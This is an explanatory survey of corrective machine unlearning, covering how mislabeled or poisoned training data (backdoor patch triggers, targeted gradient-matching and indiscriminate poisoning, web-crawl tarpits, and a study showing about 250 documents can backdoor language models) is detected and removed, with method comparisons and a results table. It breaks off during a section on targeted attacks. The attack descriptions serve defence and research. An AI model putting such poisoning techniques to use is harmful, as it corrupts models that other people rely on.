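# Corrective Unlearning: Removing the Effects of Mislabeled and Manipulated Training Data

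## What it means to correct a model after finding bad data

Corrective unlearning repairs a trained machine learning model after its developer discovers that some of the training data was bad. Annotators may have mislabeled the data, or an attacker may have manipulated it. The developer wants to remove the harm without training a new model from scratch. But developers usually find only part of the bad data, and the rest also affects the model. How far a repair that uses only the known bad examples also undoes the effect of the unknown ones is an open question.

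### A classifier with 500 bad pictures

Suppose a developer trained an image classifier, a program that names what is in a picture, on 50,000 small pictures, each labeled with one of ten classes such as airplane, cat, dog and truck. Before training, someone painted a small white patch in the bottom right corner of 500 of the pictures and changed their labels to "airplane". The developer has since found 50 of them, but the other 450 are still unidentified in the collection. These numbers match an experiment in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) that used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labeled pictures.

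To see how the patch does its damage, one needs a rough idea of training. The classifier contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. For any picture it computes a probability for each of the ten classes. The loss measures how badly this output fits the label, and the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeled class. If the label is "cat" and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives "cat" only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), records for every parameter how fast the loss would rise as that parameter grows. Training takes many small steps in the opposite direction:

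θ ← θ − λ∇L(θ)

Here L is the average loss over a batch of training examples and λ is the size of the step.

Training doesn't check whether labels are correct. If a picture of a cat with the patch is labeled "airplane", the gradient step makes the model more likely to classify that picture as an airplane. All 500 bad pictures share the patch and the label, so their gradients push the model in a common direction, and the easiest way to lower the loss on all of them is to associate the patch with "airplane". The trained model will then classify a patched truck as an airplane even if that truck was not in its training data. It works normally on pictures without the patch, so an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the problem.

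### Kinds of bad data

The patch is a trigger, and the behavior it sets off is called a backdoor. The model makes errors when the patch is in the input and otherwise behaves as it should. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets, to 2017, and the white patch uses the same method. At about the same time, other researchers introduced triggers blended into the training data. Later researchers poisoned face recognition systems using physical objects, such as sunglasses and earrings, as triggers. Clean-label attacks, in which the attacker can alter the pictures but not the labels, usually require more poisoned examples.

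Targeted poisoning needs no trigger at test time. The attacker picks one or a few inputs and plants training examples that make the model misclassify only those. Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lowers accuracy on all inputs. The simplest method is to flip labels, though this may require changing a large share of the training data. The developer can usually detect indiscriminate poisoning because standard performance measures fall, whereas backdoors and targeted attacks barely change them.

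Bad data also arises without any attacker. Researchers distinguish four kinds of label noise (wrong labels in training data), which *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) defines by what the error depends on. In symmetric noise, the error depends on neither the class nor the individual example. With K classes and an error rate η, a label stays correct with probability 1 − η and changes to each of the wrong classes with probability η/(K − 1). In asymmetric noise, the error depends on the class. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) gives the examples of trucks labeled as automobiles and deer labeled as horses. In instance-dependent noise, the error also depends on the particular picture, so a blurred deer seen from behind is more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one in profile. In open-set noise, none of the available labels is correct. *Label Noise* (2023) gives the example of a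 photograph of the golfer Tiger Woods labeled "tiger" in a collection of animal pictures scraped from the web.

Researchers often run experiments with the interclass confusion test, an artificial and rather severe form of asymmetric noise. They pick two classes, say cats and dogs, and give half the pictures in each class the other's label. On CIFAR-10 that makes 5,000 wrong labels, a tenth of the training set. Goel and colleagues include the test because annotators can confuse two classes in the same way by accident, when they misread the guidelines for telling them apart.

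These kinds of bad data differ in how much their examples have in common, which Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) call statistical regularity in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*. The model learns a single false rule from examples that share a trigger, and applies it to new inputs. Random mislabels follow no rule, so the model can fit them only by memorizing them one at a time. One repair method is therefore unlikely to work for both.

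### How bad data gets in

Large hand-labeled datasets contain more errors than their wide use suggests. RVL-CDIP is a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from American tobacco litigation, sorted into 16 document types. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had seven student volunteers check every page over about two years and found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Error rates differ widely between types, with 1.5% of résumés mislabeled and 31.3% of letters. Of the letters that got a new label, 83.9% were memos, a naturally occurring case of interclass confusion. About half of the errors, 5.17% of all pages, are open-set noise, meaning pages that fit none of the 16 types.

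ImageNet, the best-known image recognition dataset, has similar problems. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled its 50,000 validation pictures and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect; 3.8% of the pictures show nothing from any of the thousand classes. They attribute much of this to minimally trained crowd workers and to labels taken from the search query that found the picture. However, the error rate depends on which relabeling is used. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) counts 11.1% of the labels as wrong by the new relabeling and 15.7% by an older one, and the two relabelings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the pictures.

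CIFAR-10 is much cleaner. Guo found that 0.8% of its test labels differ from the majority vote of about 50 people. If the training set has the same error rate, about 400 of its 50,000 images are naturally mislabeled, nearly as many as the 500 the attacker planted in the example. The natural errors do far less harm because they do not all push the model in the same direction.

Strangers can tamper with training data scraped from the web. Image datasets often list web addresses and leave the download to the user, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can choose which images users download from it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, cite an estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two such datasets this way for about $60. In a dataset of 400 million images, that is 40,000 images.

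Some people already feed bad data to AI developers on purpose. Zhang and colleagues traced the output of tools that opponents of AI run on their websites. These tools include "tarpits", which trap data-collecting programs in an endless maze of generated pages, and a service that supplies plausible text and code with deliberate mistakes. They found 564 such documents in Common Crawl, the public web archive from which developers draw much of their text, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a released training dataset. These documents are a tiny share of the data, but in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to compromise language models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as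 the smallest. The two counts are not directly comparable, because Souly and colleagues designed their documents to implant a backdoor, while tarpits are mainly meant to waste crawlers' time.

There are few documented attacks on working systems. NIST lists the Microsoft chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016; mass emails meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter; and doctored ransomware samples on the malware-sharing service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them.

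### What the developer has in hand

The forget set is the 50 pictures that the developer has identified as bad and gives to the unlearning method. The other 49,950 form the retain set, a slightly misleading name because 450 of them are also bad. The identified fraction, α, is the share of all bad examples that are in the forget set, here 50/500 = 0.1.

A developer could reach this position by carefully examining 5,000 of the 50,000 pictures, chosen at random. If 1% of the whole collection is bad, the developer should find about 50 bad pictures and could estimate that about 450 remain, without knowing which they are. Goel and colleagues have this kind of inspection in mind when they assume that the forget set is a random, and therefore representative, sample of all the bad data. A tip-off about one malicious uploader would give a less representative sample, and the developer would then have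 little idea of α.

Software can extend the search, but it can miss systematic errors. The common detection tools train a model on the suspect data and flag the labels that differ from the model's predictions. Larson and Leach found that this fails on RVL-CDIP, where errors are frequent and systematic, because the model learns the wrong convention and then predicts the wrong labels with high confidence.

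A developer who finds 50 bad pictures can delete them and retrain the model. This is easy for a small classifier, but retraining a large model costs most of what the original training did, and in the meantime the developer must either withdraw the service or leave a faulty model running. Retraining is sometimes impossible because privacy rules, licenses or operational limits prevent access to the original data, as Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subtract the Corruption*. In the example, retraining would also not work as intended, since the new model would learn the patch from the 450 pictures still in the retain set.

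Unlearning methods try to get the effect of deleting data with less computation than retraining the whole model. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) divides them into two classes. Exact unlearning still retrains but limits how much data is involved. For instance, a developer can train several models on separate slices of the data and combine their predictions by majority vote. Deleting a picture then requires retraining only the model that was trained on it. Approximate unlearning adjusts the parameters of the existing model, aiming to get close to the model that retraining would have produced.

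For some simple models, exact removal takes very little computation. Cao and Yang observed in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015) that many learning algorithms use the training data only through a small number of sums. A basic spam filter, for example, stores how many spam messages contain a given word, so forgetting a message means subtracting one from a few counts. For a detector of malicious JavaScript, this approach cut the time to forget a polluted example from over a day to less than a second. It doesn't work for neural networks, because each training step starts from parameters shaped by all the earlier steps, which leaves no separate term for one example to subtract. Most work on neural networks therefore uses approximate methods.

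### Three simple repairs

Fine-tuning on the retain set is the mildest method. The developer continues ordinary training on only the 49,950 remaining pictures and relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from data they are no longer trained on. In the example, this may not do much to remove the patch's effect. A well-trained model already has a low loss on the retain set, so the gradients are small and the parameters barely change. The retain set also still contains the 450 bad pictures that nobody removed, so the model continues to be trained on the patch.

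Gradient ascent uses the forget set instead and reverses the sign of the training step:

θ ← θ + λ∇L_f(θ)

where L_f is the average loss on the forget set. Each step makes "airplane" less probable for the 50 patched pictures. The method is cheap, as one pass over the forget set handles a thousandth as many pictures as one pass over the training data. It can also reach beyond the 50, because the parameters that connect the patch with "airplane" are the same for every patched picture. Its weakness is that the loss has no upper limit. It keeps growing as the probability of the label approaches zero, so the procedure has no natural end, and a developer who lets it run too long wrecks the model. The model can also satisfy the objective in an unwanted way, by giving "airplane" a lower probability for all pictures, real airplanes included.

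With random labeling, the developer assigns each picture in the forget set a random class and trains on it in the normal direction, which avoids the runaway loss. Since the new labels follow no pattern, the best general rule the model can learn is that a patch is unrelated to the class. A variant, Bad Teacher, trains the model to imitate an untrained network's outputs on the forget set. But a model that guesses on patched pictures is still wrong about most of them. The developer in the example wants the model to classify a patched truck as "truck", and random labels contain no information about the correct class. Gradient ascent doesn't identify the correct class either, since ruling out "airplane" leaves nine others.

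Developers can also combine the steps, for instance by running gradient ascent first and then fine-tuning on the retain set to restore lost accuracy. The fine-tuning trains the model on the 450 undiscovered pictures again, because they are still in the retain set.

### From deletion requests to correction

Most research on unlearning has grown out of privacy law. By October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under the European Union's "right to be forgotten". Cao and Yang took up the harder problem of removing data that a system has already learned from. Besides protecting privacy, they wanted a security system to recover after an attacker had polluted its training data, and they wanted users to be able to remove errors. For example, one member of their lab lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The lab member kept receiving news about the show even after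 deleting the search from the history.

An earlier method for repairing polluted models required someone to identify the polluted data first. In *Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning*, Cao, Yu and colleagues (2018) introduced KARMA, a system that searches for polluted training examples automatically and spares administrators much of the manual effort. Other researchers tested unlearning methods on backdoors or mislabeled examples, generally as separate problems. Goel and colleagues (2024) treated both as "corrective" unlearning. They offered no new algorithm, but they dropped the assumption that the developer knows exactly which records to delete. That assumption holds when a person asks for their data to be deleted, but a developer with a poisoned dataset usually can't identify all the bad records.

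## How success differs from privacy deletion

When someone asks a company to delete a photograph, the model should end up as if that photograph had never been in the training data. Most unlearning methods aim for a precise version of this standard, called retrain indistinguishability. A developer repairing a poisoned classifier wants it to give correct answers instead, and a model can meet either goal without meeting the other.

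### Matching a retrained model

Training involves chance. The starting parameters and the order of the pictures are random, so retraining twice without the forget set gives two slightly different models. The criterion therefore compares probabilities. Let U be the model that an unlearning method produces and T a model retrained from scratch on the retain set. For every set R of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T ∈ R] + δ

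Pr[T ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ

R can stand for any property, such as giving "cat" a probability above 0.9 for one particular photograph. Suppose 20% of retrained models have that property. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, between 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearned models must have it. If ε and δ are both zero, the two kinds of model have the same distribution, and the unlearning is exact. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the report on the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, compares methods by fixing δ at a small value and computing ε for each.

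Researchers can prove that a method meets the criterion for some simple models. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) notes that most work on deep networks checks this by experiment instead.

The criterion doesn't require the model to get the deleted examples wrong. A retrained model recognizes most cats it has never seen, so an unlearned model should usually recognize the cat in a deleted photograph too. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) points out that too many errors on the deleted examples can even leak information. If a good classifier fails badly on one ordinary photograph, an observer may guess that someone had that photograph removed.

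### Membership inference as an audit

An auditor can't compare all possible models, so the usual check is a guessing game, which Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) describe in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. A challenger trains a model, unlearns some examples, and then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker one of the unlearned examples or a new one that the model never saw. The attacker, who also has the unlearned model, must guess which kind of example it is. If unlearning worked perfectly, the attacker can do no better than 50%.

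A weak attacker makes this test too easy to pass. The common attack trains one classifier to separate the model's outputs on forgotten examples from its outputs on unseen ones, and applies the same rule to every picture. But pictures differ in difficulty. A probability of 0.7 for the correct class may be suspiciously high for a blurred deer and suspiciously low for a sharp one. Hayes and colleagues therefore built a separate test for each picture:

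1. Train many models. In some, the picture was in the training data and then unlearned; in the others, the picture was never there.
2. Record the probability p that each model gives to the picture's label, rescaled as log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from the first group and one to the values from the second.
4. Compute the same value for the model under audit and see which curve makes it more likely.

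The test used more than 10,000 unlearned models on CIFAR-10. The common attack was right more than 78% of the time before unlearning and less than 55% of the time after unlearning with the two best methods, which looks like near-complete deletion. But the per-picture attack could still distinguish many of the unlearned models from retrained ones.

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) used such guesses to calculate a lower bound on ε. They set aside 4,500 pictures from CIFAR-100, trained on a random half of them, and then unlearned that half. The auditor guessed which pictures were in that half, and more correct guesses meant a higher bound. Fine-tuning on the retain set and gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning both gave a bound of about 80 at 95% confidence. Since e^80 has 35 digits, these methods offer no meaningful guarantee on that data. On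 a model trained on Shakespeare's plays, however, the bound for gradient ascent was only 0.17.

The audit can expose bad unlearning, but a low bound doesn't prove that a method works. The audit gave a bound near zero for one method with a mathematical guarantee, even when that method's settings were so loose that the guarantee allowed ε = 100,000.

### Corrected accuracy and retain accuracy

Goel and colleagues replace the comparison of models with two accuracies. Let M be the repaired model, x an input and y its true label. Then

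corrected accuracy(α) = Pr[M(x) = y | x is in the affected domain]

retain accuracy(α) = Pr[M(x) = y | x is outside the affected domain]

In the running example, the affected domain is all pictures with the white patch. Both accuracies depend on the identified fraction α because the unlearning method that produces M receives only the bad examples the developer has found. The ideal is a model retrained without any of the bad data. Researchers can train it because they planted the bad data themselves, but a developer with 450 unidentified pictures can't.

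Success is measured by how large α must be before corrected accuracy reaches a fixed fraction of the ideal, say 0.9. If the ideal model classifies 90% of new patched pictures correctly, the corrected model has to reach 81%. A method that does this at α = 0.1 needs 50 of the 500 bad pictures, while one that requires α = 0.9 needs 450.

This measure suits severe corruption better than mild corruption because it ignores how accurate the model was before repair. If bad labels lowered accuracy on two classes only from 90% to 82%, the unrepaired model would already pass. Testing only on new pictures can also miss mild corruption. When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training pictures, accuracy on new pictures of the two classes hardly changed, but the models still misclassified the swapped pictures. Goel and colleagues recommend checking new inputs and the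 bad training examples separately.

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) describe the same difference in terms of the privacy criterion. They propose using "untraining" for matching a model retrained without the forget set, and reserving "unlearning" for matching one retrained without any example of the unwanted behavior. This definition of unlearning is stricter than Goel and colleagues' comparison of accuracies because the whole distribution of models has to match.

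### One backdoor, two verdicts

Suppose the developer in the running example deletes the 50 patched pictures and retrains. This is a perfect privacy deletion. The new model was trained without the forget set, so ε is zero and no membership attack can do better than chance. But the backdoor survives because the other 450 patched pictures are still in the retain set. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, retraining had no effect on the backdoor until the forget set held about 80% of the bad pictures.

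The developer could even leave the faulty model alone and come close to meeting the privacy criterion. Triantafillou and colleagues explain why with a memorization score, which the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman introduced in 2020. For a training example x with label y, the score is

Pr[f(x) = y | trained with x] − Pr[f(x) = y | trained without x]

where f is the trained model. One patched picture scores near zero, since the remaining 499 teach the model the same thing. Removing 50 of them changes little either. If a forget set contains only such examples, the untouched model is already a good approximation of the retrained one. A sensitive per-picture attack might still pick up slightly higher confidence on the 50.

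Suppose someone writes the correct labels on the 50 pictures and the developer fine-tunes the faulty model on them. A model retrained without these pictures would classify nearly all of them as airplanes because it would still learn from the other 450, while the fine-tuned model assigns their true classes. An auditor could easily tell the two models apart, so the repair fails the privacy criterion. It may still succeed as a correction if the fine-tuning breaks the link between the patch and "airplane" rather than just teaching the model 50 exceptions. To find out, the developer has to test the model on patched pictures that were not used in the repair.

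The ideal model for correction, retrained without all 500 bad pictures, fails the privacy criterion for the same reason. If the undiscovered pictures are enough to preserve a backdoor, no model can meet both criteria, because privacy requires a model indistinguishable from one retrained with those pictures still in the data, and that model has the backdoor.

This is the strongest of the three differences that Goel and colleagues see between correction and privacy deletion. In their view, privacy deletion is essentially a computational problem, because retraining always gives the right answer but takes a lot of computation. Correction is also a statistical problem when α is below 1. More computation on the retain set won't help, because the method must infer from the known bad examples what the unknown ones have in common.

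The argument is weaker when the bad examples have little in common. A random mislabel, such as a picture of a cat labeled "chair", has a high memorization score, so retraining without the picture removes the error. Random mislabels left in the retain set still do some harm, but Schoepf and colleagues argue that it is confined to those examples. If so, retraining repairs the damage roughly in proportion to the number of errors found, whereas when the bad examples share a trigger, it may repair nothing until the developer has found most of them.

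### Should removing data raise accuracy?

Goel and colleagues also argue that deleting good private data usually makes a model a little less accurate, while removing bad data should make it more accurate. Kurmanji and colleagues' experiments support the second claim. They took five classes of CIFAR-10 with 100 training pictures each and swapped the labels of half the pictures in two of the classes. A ResNet, a common type of image network, had an error rate of 56% on those two classes. Retraining without the 100 mislabeled pictures cut it to 24%.

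The same experiment shows that an unlearning method can do better than retraining, even at α = 1. SCRUB, which Kurmanji and colleagues introduced, pushes the model away from its old outputs on the forget set while keeping it close to them on the retain set. Its error rate was 19%, five points lower than that of the retrained model. This difference would count against SCRUB under the privacy criterion, but it is an improvement when the goal is correction. One possible reason is that the retrained model never saw half the pictures of the two classes, while SCRUB started from a network that had learned something about their appearance despite the wrong labels. But with another network, All-CNN, SCRUB had the higher error rate, at 26% compared with 19% for retraining. Each figure averages only three runs on a very small dataset, so neither method is clearly better.

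The first half of the argument is true in general but often matters little in practice. Deleting 50 ordinary pictures from 50,000 would hardly affect accuracy. Accuracy falls more when the deletion is large, or when the method adds noise to the model to secure a formal guarantee. Removing bad data can also lower accuracy when the mislabeled pictures belong to none of the classes.

The difference in aims affects which methods make sense. Random labeling may be tolerable for deleting a portrait, although it can raise the model's error on that portrait above that of a retrained model. But it doesn't correct the model's prediction for an image of a truck with a patch added.

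### No secrecy for the bad data

Corrective unlearning also has fewer constraints than privacy deletion. Nobody is harmed if an outsider works out that a poisoned picture was in the training data, so the developer can keep the forget set, study it, relabel it and train on it again.

Keeping the forget set is a problem in privacy deletion. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen et al., 2026) points out that most methods need the data that the person wants deleted. Organizations often collect deletion requests and process them in batches, so the data may stay in storage for months, where a breach could expose it. The developer with 50 patched pictures does not have this problem and would benefit from keeping them as test cases.

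Bad data can also be private. Goel and colleagues test corrections on datasets that include lymph node scans, and a scan with the wrong diagnosis is still a patient's record. A repair can also harm the privacy of people whose data was never bad. Hayes and colleagues found that SCRUB and one other leading method made more than half of the retained training examples easier to identify than before. A developer who doesn't need to keep the forget set secret may therefore still need to check what the repair reveals about people in the retained data.

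### Healing, and what an average hides

Attack success rate is the simplest measure of whether a backdoor is gone, but a low rate doesn't show that the model classifies patched pictures correctly. Suppose that after a repair, the model no longer classifies patched pictures as airplanes but spreads them evenly over the other nine classes. The attack success rate falls to zero, yet only about 11% of the answers are correct. This can't happen with two classes, because any picture the model doesn't assign to the attacker's class goes to the correct one.

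Schoepf and colleagues call a bad training example "healed" if the repaired model predicts its true label. Their healed score is the share of all bad training examples, found or not, that are healed. This differs from corrected accuracy on new inputs, because a model could memorize the correct labels of the training examples and still misclassify new inputs that contain the trigger. They multiply the healed score by "utility", the model's accuracy on a clean test set, so that a method can't score well by ruining the model or leaving it unchanged.

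The product still needs careful reading because it weights utility and healing equally. A model with 90% utility and 50% healed scores 45, as does one with 50% utility and 90% healed. If patched pictures are rare, most users would find the second model far worse.

Averaging over tasks also hides where a method fails. Schoepf and colleagues put 1,000 bad pictures in CIFAR-10 and tested three kinds of corruption at ten values, from 0.1 to 1, of α, the fraction of bad pictures found. Gradient ascent had a higher average score than retraining without the forget set (55.5 versus 48.5), but it fails on whole regions of the tasks and does worse when the bad examples have little in common. The average also gives α = 1 the same weight as α = 0.1, although a developer who has found 50 of 500 bad pictures cares only about α = 0.1.

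Potion, a method designed to remove backdoors, healed 49.4% of the bad examples on average, with an average utility of 53.1%. Multiplying these averages gives 26.2%, but when healing and utility are multiplied for each run first, the average product is 36.2%. The second figure can be higher only if high healing and high utility tend to occur in the same runs. Potion therefore scores well on both measures for some tasks and badly on both for others, and few of its results are close to its averages.

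### Choosing settings without true labels

Every unlearning method has settings, such as how many steps of gradient ascent to take. In an experiment, researchers can try many settings and keep the one with the highest corrected accuracy, but developers usually lack the true labels for the affected domain that they would need to measure it. Picking the setting with the best overall accuracy doesn't work either, because a model that still has the backdoor will still score well.

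In privacy deletion, a developer can tell how much forgetting is enough without retraining the model. Kurmanji and colleagues save a copy of the model after each round of unlearning. At the end, they measure the error on held-out examples of the same kind as the forget set, then go back to the copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. This method doesn't suit backdoors, because the developer wants patched pictures to get their true labels, not a natural-looking error rate on the attacker's labels.

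Goel and colleagues propose a score that needs no true labels for the forget set:

score = ½ × (accuracy on a validation set) + ½ × (share of the forget set whose predicted class changed)

In the running example, suppose every candidate model has 90% validation accuracy. The untouched model scores 0.45, and one that changes its answer on all 50 pictures scores 0.95. But the score is the same whether the model now classifies the patched trucks as trucks or frogs, so it measures whether answers changed, not whether they became correct. New errors can also raise the score. A model trained on swapped labels may still classify some mislabeled cats as cats, and a repair that makes it classify them as dogs increases its score.

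Weighting the two measures equally is also a choice. It means that changing the prediction for five more of the 50 pictures offsets a ten-point loss in validation accuracy, a trade few developers would accept. One method in Goel and colleagues' benchmark lost about nine points of retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this rule.

The rule is most useful when nobody can supply correct labels. A person could label 50 small pictures of animals and vehicles in a few minutes, and the developer could hold some back to measure healing directly. If the trigger is visible, the developer can do better by adding it to clean pictures with known labels, which gives an estimate of corrected accuracy on new inputs. Both methods may be impossible with medical scans or an invisible trigger.

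Sometimes even the affected domain is unknown. An attacker who wants one picture misclassified will try to hide which one, so the developer doesn't know where to measure corrected accuracy. With indiscriminate poisoning, the affected domain includes every input, so there are none left on which to measure retain accuracy. Goel and colleagues accept that such cases may need separate objectives.

### Where the retraining standard still fits

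The retraining standard has critics within privacy research too. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) objects that researchers treat retraining as an unquestioned baseline and reduce unlearning to approximating it. Kurmanji and colleagues report two older objections. First, training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce nearly identical parameters, so similarity to a retrained model doesn't prove that the deleted data has no remaining influence. Second, retraining with different settings produces different models, so a sound method may score poorly because it doesn't match a particular one.

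Still, unlike accuracy, the standard specifies what the method must remove. *Position* (2026), a paper on the loose use of "unlearning" in language model research, would reserve the word for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, always with retraining as the baseline. On this view, a repair that only changes a model's behavior may be valuable but is not unlearning. The dispute is partly about words, but the stricter definition guards against treating right answers as proof of removal, since a model that gives them may still carry traces of the data behind the wrong ones.

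When the forget set contains all the bad data (α = 1), the choice between the two standards matters much less. The retain set is then clean, so retraining without the forget set is the same as retraining without any bad data, as Triantafillou and colleagues observe. It is hard to know that α is 1, but a developer who does know, for instance because all the bad data came from a single uploader whose every contribution is on record, can use the retrained model as the reference for both purposes. Even then, a correction that beats the retrained model on accuracy shouldn't count as a failure.

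Retraining also remains the standard when the law requires deletion. Suppose one of the mislabeled pictures shows a person who has asked for its removal. The developer may no longer relabel the picture and train on it, even if that would help the repair. Newatia and colleagues evaluate their method for both privacy and correction. For privacy, they measure how far its accuracy and its exposure to membership inference on the forget set differ from those of a retrained model. For correction, they measure accuracy on the corrupted data. A developer who must both delete data and correct the model would need both kinds of evaluation.

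With a backdoor and a low α, the two duties seem to conflict, since a model without the backdoor can't match one retrained on data that includes the 450 remaining pictures. But the definition that Sarmasarkar and colleagues use allows comparison with any fixed training procedure that uses only the retain set, including one that first filters out suspicious pictures. A model retrained without any of the 500 pictures would then qualify, as long as the filter would have removed the 450 without using the other 50.

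## Experiments in which all the poisoned data is known

When the developer has found all the bad examples, a model retrained without them is the right target for both deletion and correction. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight methods that need far less computation could match retraining under these favorable conditions, and none of them matched it on every attack.

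### The test

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Poison a small part of the training data.
2. Train a model on all the data and measure the poison's effect.
3. Run an unlearning method with all the poisoned examples as the forget set.
4. Measure the effect again and compare it with that of a retrained model.

Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs, or passes over the training data. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, for 10 epochs on 25,000 IMDb film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. They usually poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the data, which is 750 to 1,250 images on CIFAR-10. Each unlearning method could use at most 10% as much computation as the original training, or ten epochs for the ResNet-18 and one for GPT-2. The researchers consider this limit generous, because a tenth of the cost of training a large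 model is still a lot of money.

### The methods

Two of the eight methods are plain fine-tuning on the retain set and gradient ascent on the forget set. A third, noisy gradient descent, adds random noise to each fine-tuning step:

θ ← θ − λ(∇L_r(θ) + ξ)

Here L_r is the average loss on the retain set and ξ is a fresh draw of normally distributed noise. The noise gradually blurs what the parameters carry over from the poisoned model, while the gradient keeps the model accurate on the retain set. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (Sepahvand, Thudi et al., 2025) analyzes a version that also uses noise in the original training. It proves that the gap to a retrained model shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, down to a small floor. The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of a bound on the deleted example's influence. However, the proof covers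 one deleted example at a time, while poisoning attacks involve groups, and the existing bounds for groups were too loose to match the paper's experiments.

NegGrad+ combines fine-tuning with gradient ascent by minimizing

β·L_r(θ) − (1 − β)·L_f(θ)

Pawelczyk and colleagues set β to 0.999, so the forget set gets only a thousandth of the weight. SCRUB compares the new model's class probabilities with those of the old model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. SCRUB minimizes

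KL_r(θ) + L_r(θ) − KL_f(θ)

where KL_r and KL_f are the average divergences on the retain set and the forget set.

Two further methods save computation by changing only the last three layers of the network. One resets these layers and trains them from scratch on the retain set, while the other continues training them without a reset. The eighth method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, shrinks parameters that matter much more for the forget set than for the rest of the data.

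### Recovering lost accuracy

In the indiscriminate attack, the attacker first computes the parameters θ_bad of a model that performs poorly, then alters the poisoned pictures until their gradient cancels that of the clean pictures:

∇L_clean(θ_bad) + ∇L_poison(θ_bad) ≈ 0

Gradient descent comes to rest where the gradient is zero, so training on the mixture can end at or near the bad model. Pawelczyk and colleagues put no limit on how much the attacker could alter a picture. They concede that this may be unrealistic, but they wanted a strong effect for the methods to remove. Test accuracy after ten epochs of unlearning, in percent, was as follows:

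| Method | 750 poisons | 1,000 poisons | 1,250 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 81.67 | 77.20 | 69.62 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 87.71 | 87.57 | 86.69 |
| SCRUB | 85.48 | 85.45 | 84.15 |
| Fine-tuning the last three layers | 71.20 | 72.69 | 63.80 |
| Retraining the last three layers | 49.90 | 50.65 | 43.26 |
| NegGrad+ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gradient ascent | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Full retraining | 89.24 | 89.24 | 89.24 |

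Plain fine-tuning did best, recovering 80% of the lost accuracy with 750 poisons and 87% with 1,250. SCRUB recovered between half and three quarters of it. This contradicts the paper's text, which says that SCRUB "completely fails to mitigate targeted or indiscriminate data poisoning". The paper's figures for indiscriminate poisoning show that SCRUB gained 3.8 points in the mildest case and 14.5 in the most severe.

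Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced the model's accuracy to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. NegGrad+ did so even though the forget set had little weight, perhaps because the unbounded loss on the forget set eventually outweighed everything else. The result for noisy gradient descent is unclear because the table's heading groups it with the two methods at 10%, but the caption names only those two.

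The last-layer methods left the model worse than no repair. Retraining the last three layers works well when the earlier layers are undamaged. On a milder kind of poison, described below, it kept accuracy at 88.8%. The fall to 49.9% here therefore suggests that the indiscriminate attack had damaged the earlier layers, which the method doesn't change. Hoang, Rana and colleagues (2023), in *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks*, found a related problem when they deleted 500 ordinary pictures from another network. After they retrained only its last layers, the network misclassified just 0.12% of the deleted pictures, compared with 9.28% for a fully retrained model, so the earlier layers had probably kept information about them. Frozen layers don't so easily explain why continuing to train the last three layers on clean data lowered accuracy from 81.67% to 71.20%.

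### Targeted attacks and a backdoor

The targeted attack on the ResNet-18, aimed at a single test picture, uses a technique called gradient matching. The attacker takes 750 training pictures that belong to the class the model should wrongly predict and alters them slightly, so that their combined gradient points in the same direction as

∇ℓ(target picture, attacker's label)

where ℓ is the loss on a single example. Each training step that fits the altered pictures then also moves the model toward the wrong answer on the target. The labels of the 750 pictures are correct, so a developer who finds them has nothing to relabel.

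Against this attack, fine-tuning and the two last-layer methods kept the model accurate but did little or nothing to stop the misclassification. SCRUB also failed, and NegGrad+ never came close to removing the poison. Gradient ascent reduced the attack's success somewhat but lowered test accuracy by well over ten points.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tried the attack on 100 randomly chosen test pictures, but it failed in 71.2% of cases, so their unlearning results are based only on the remainder.

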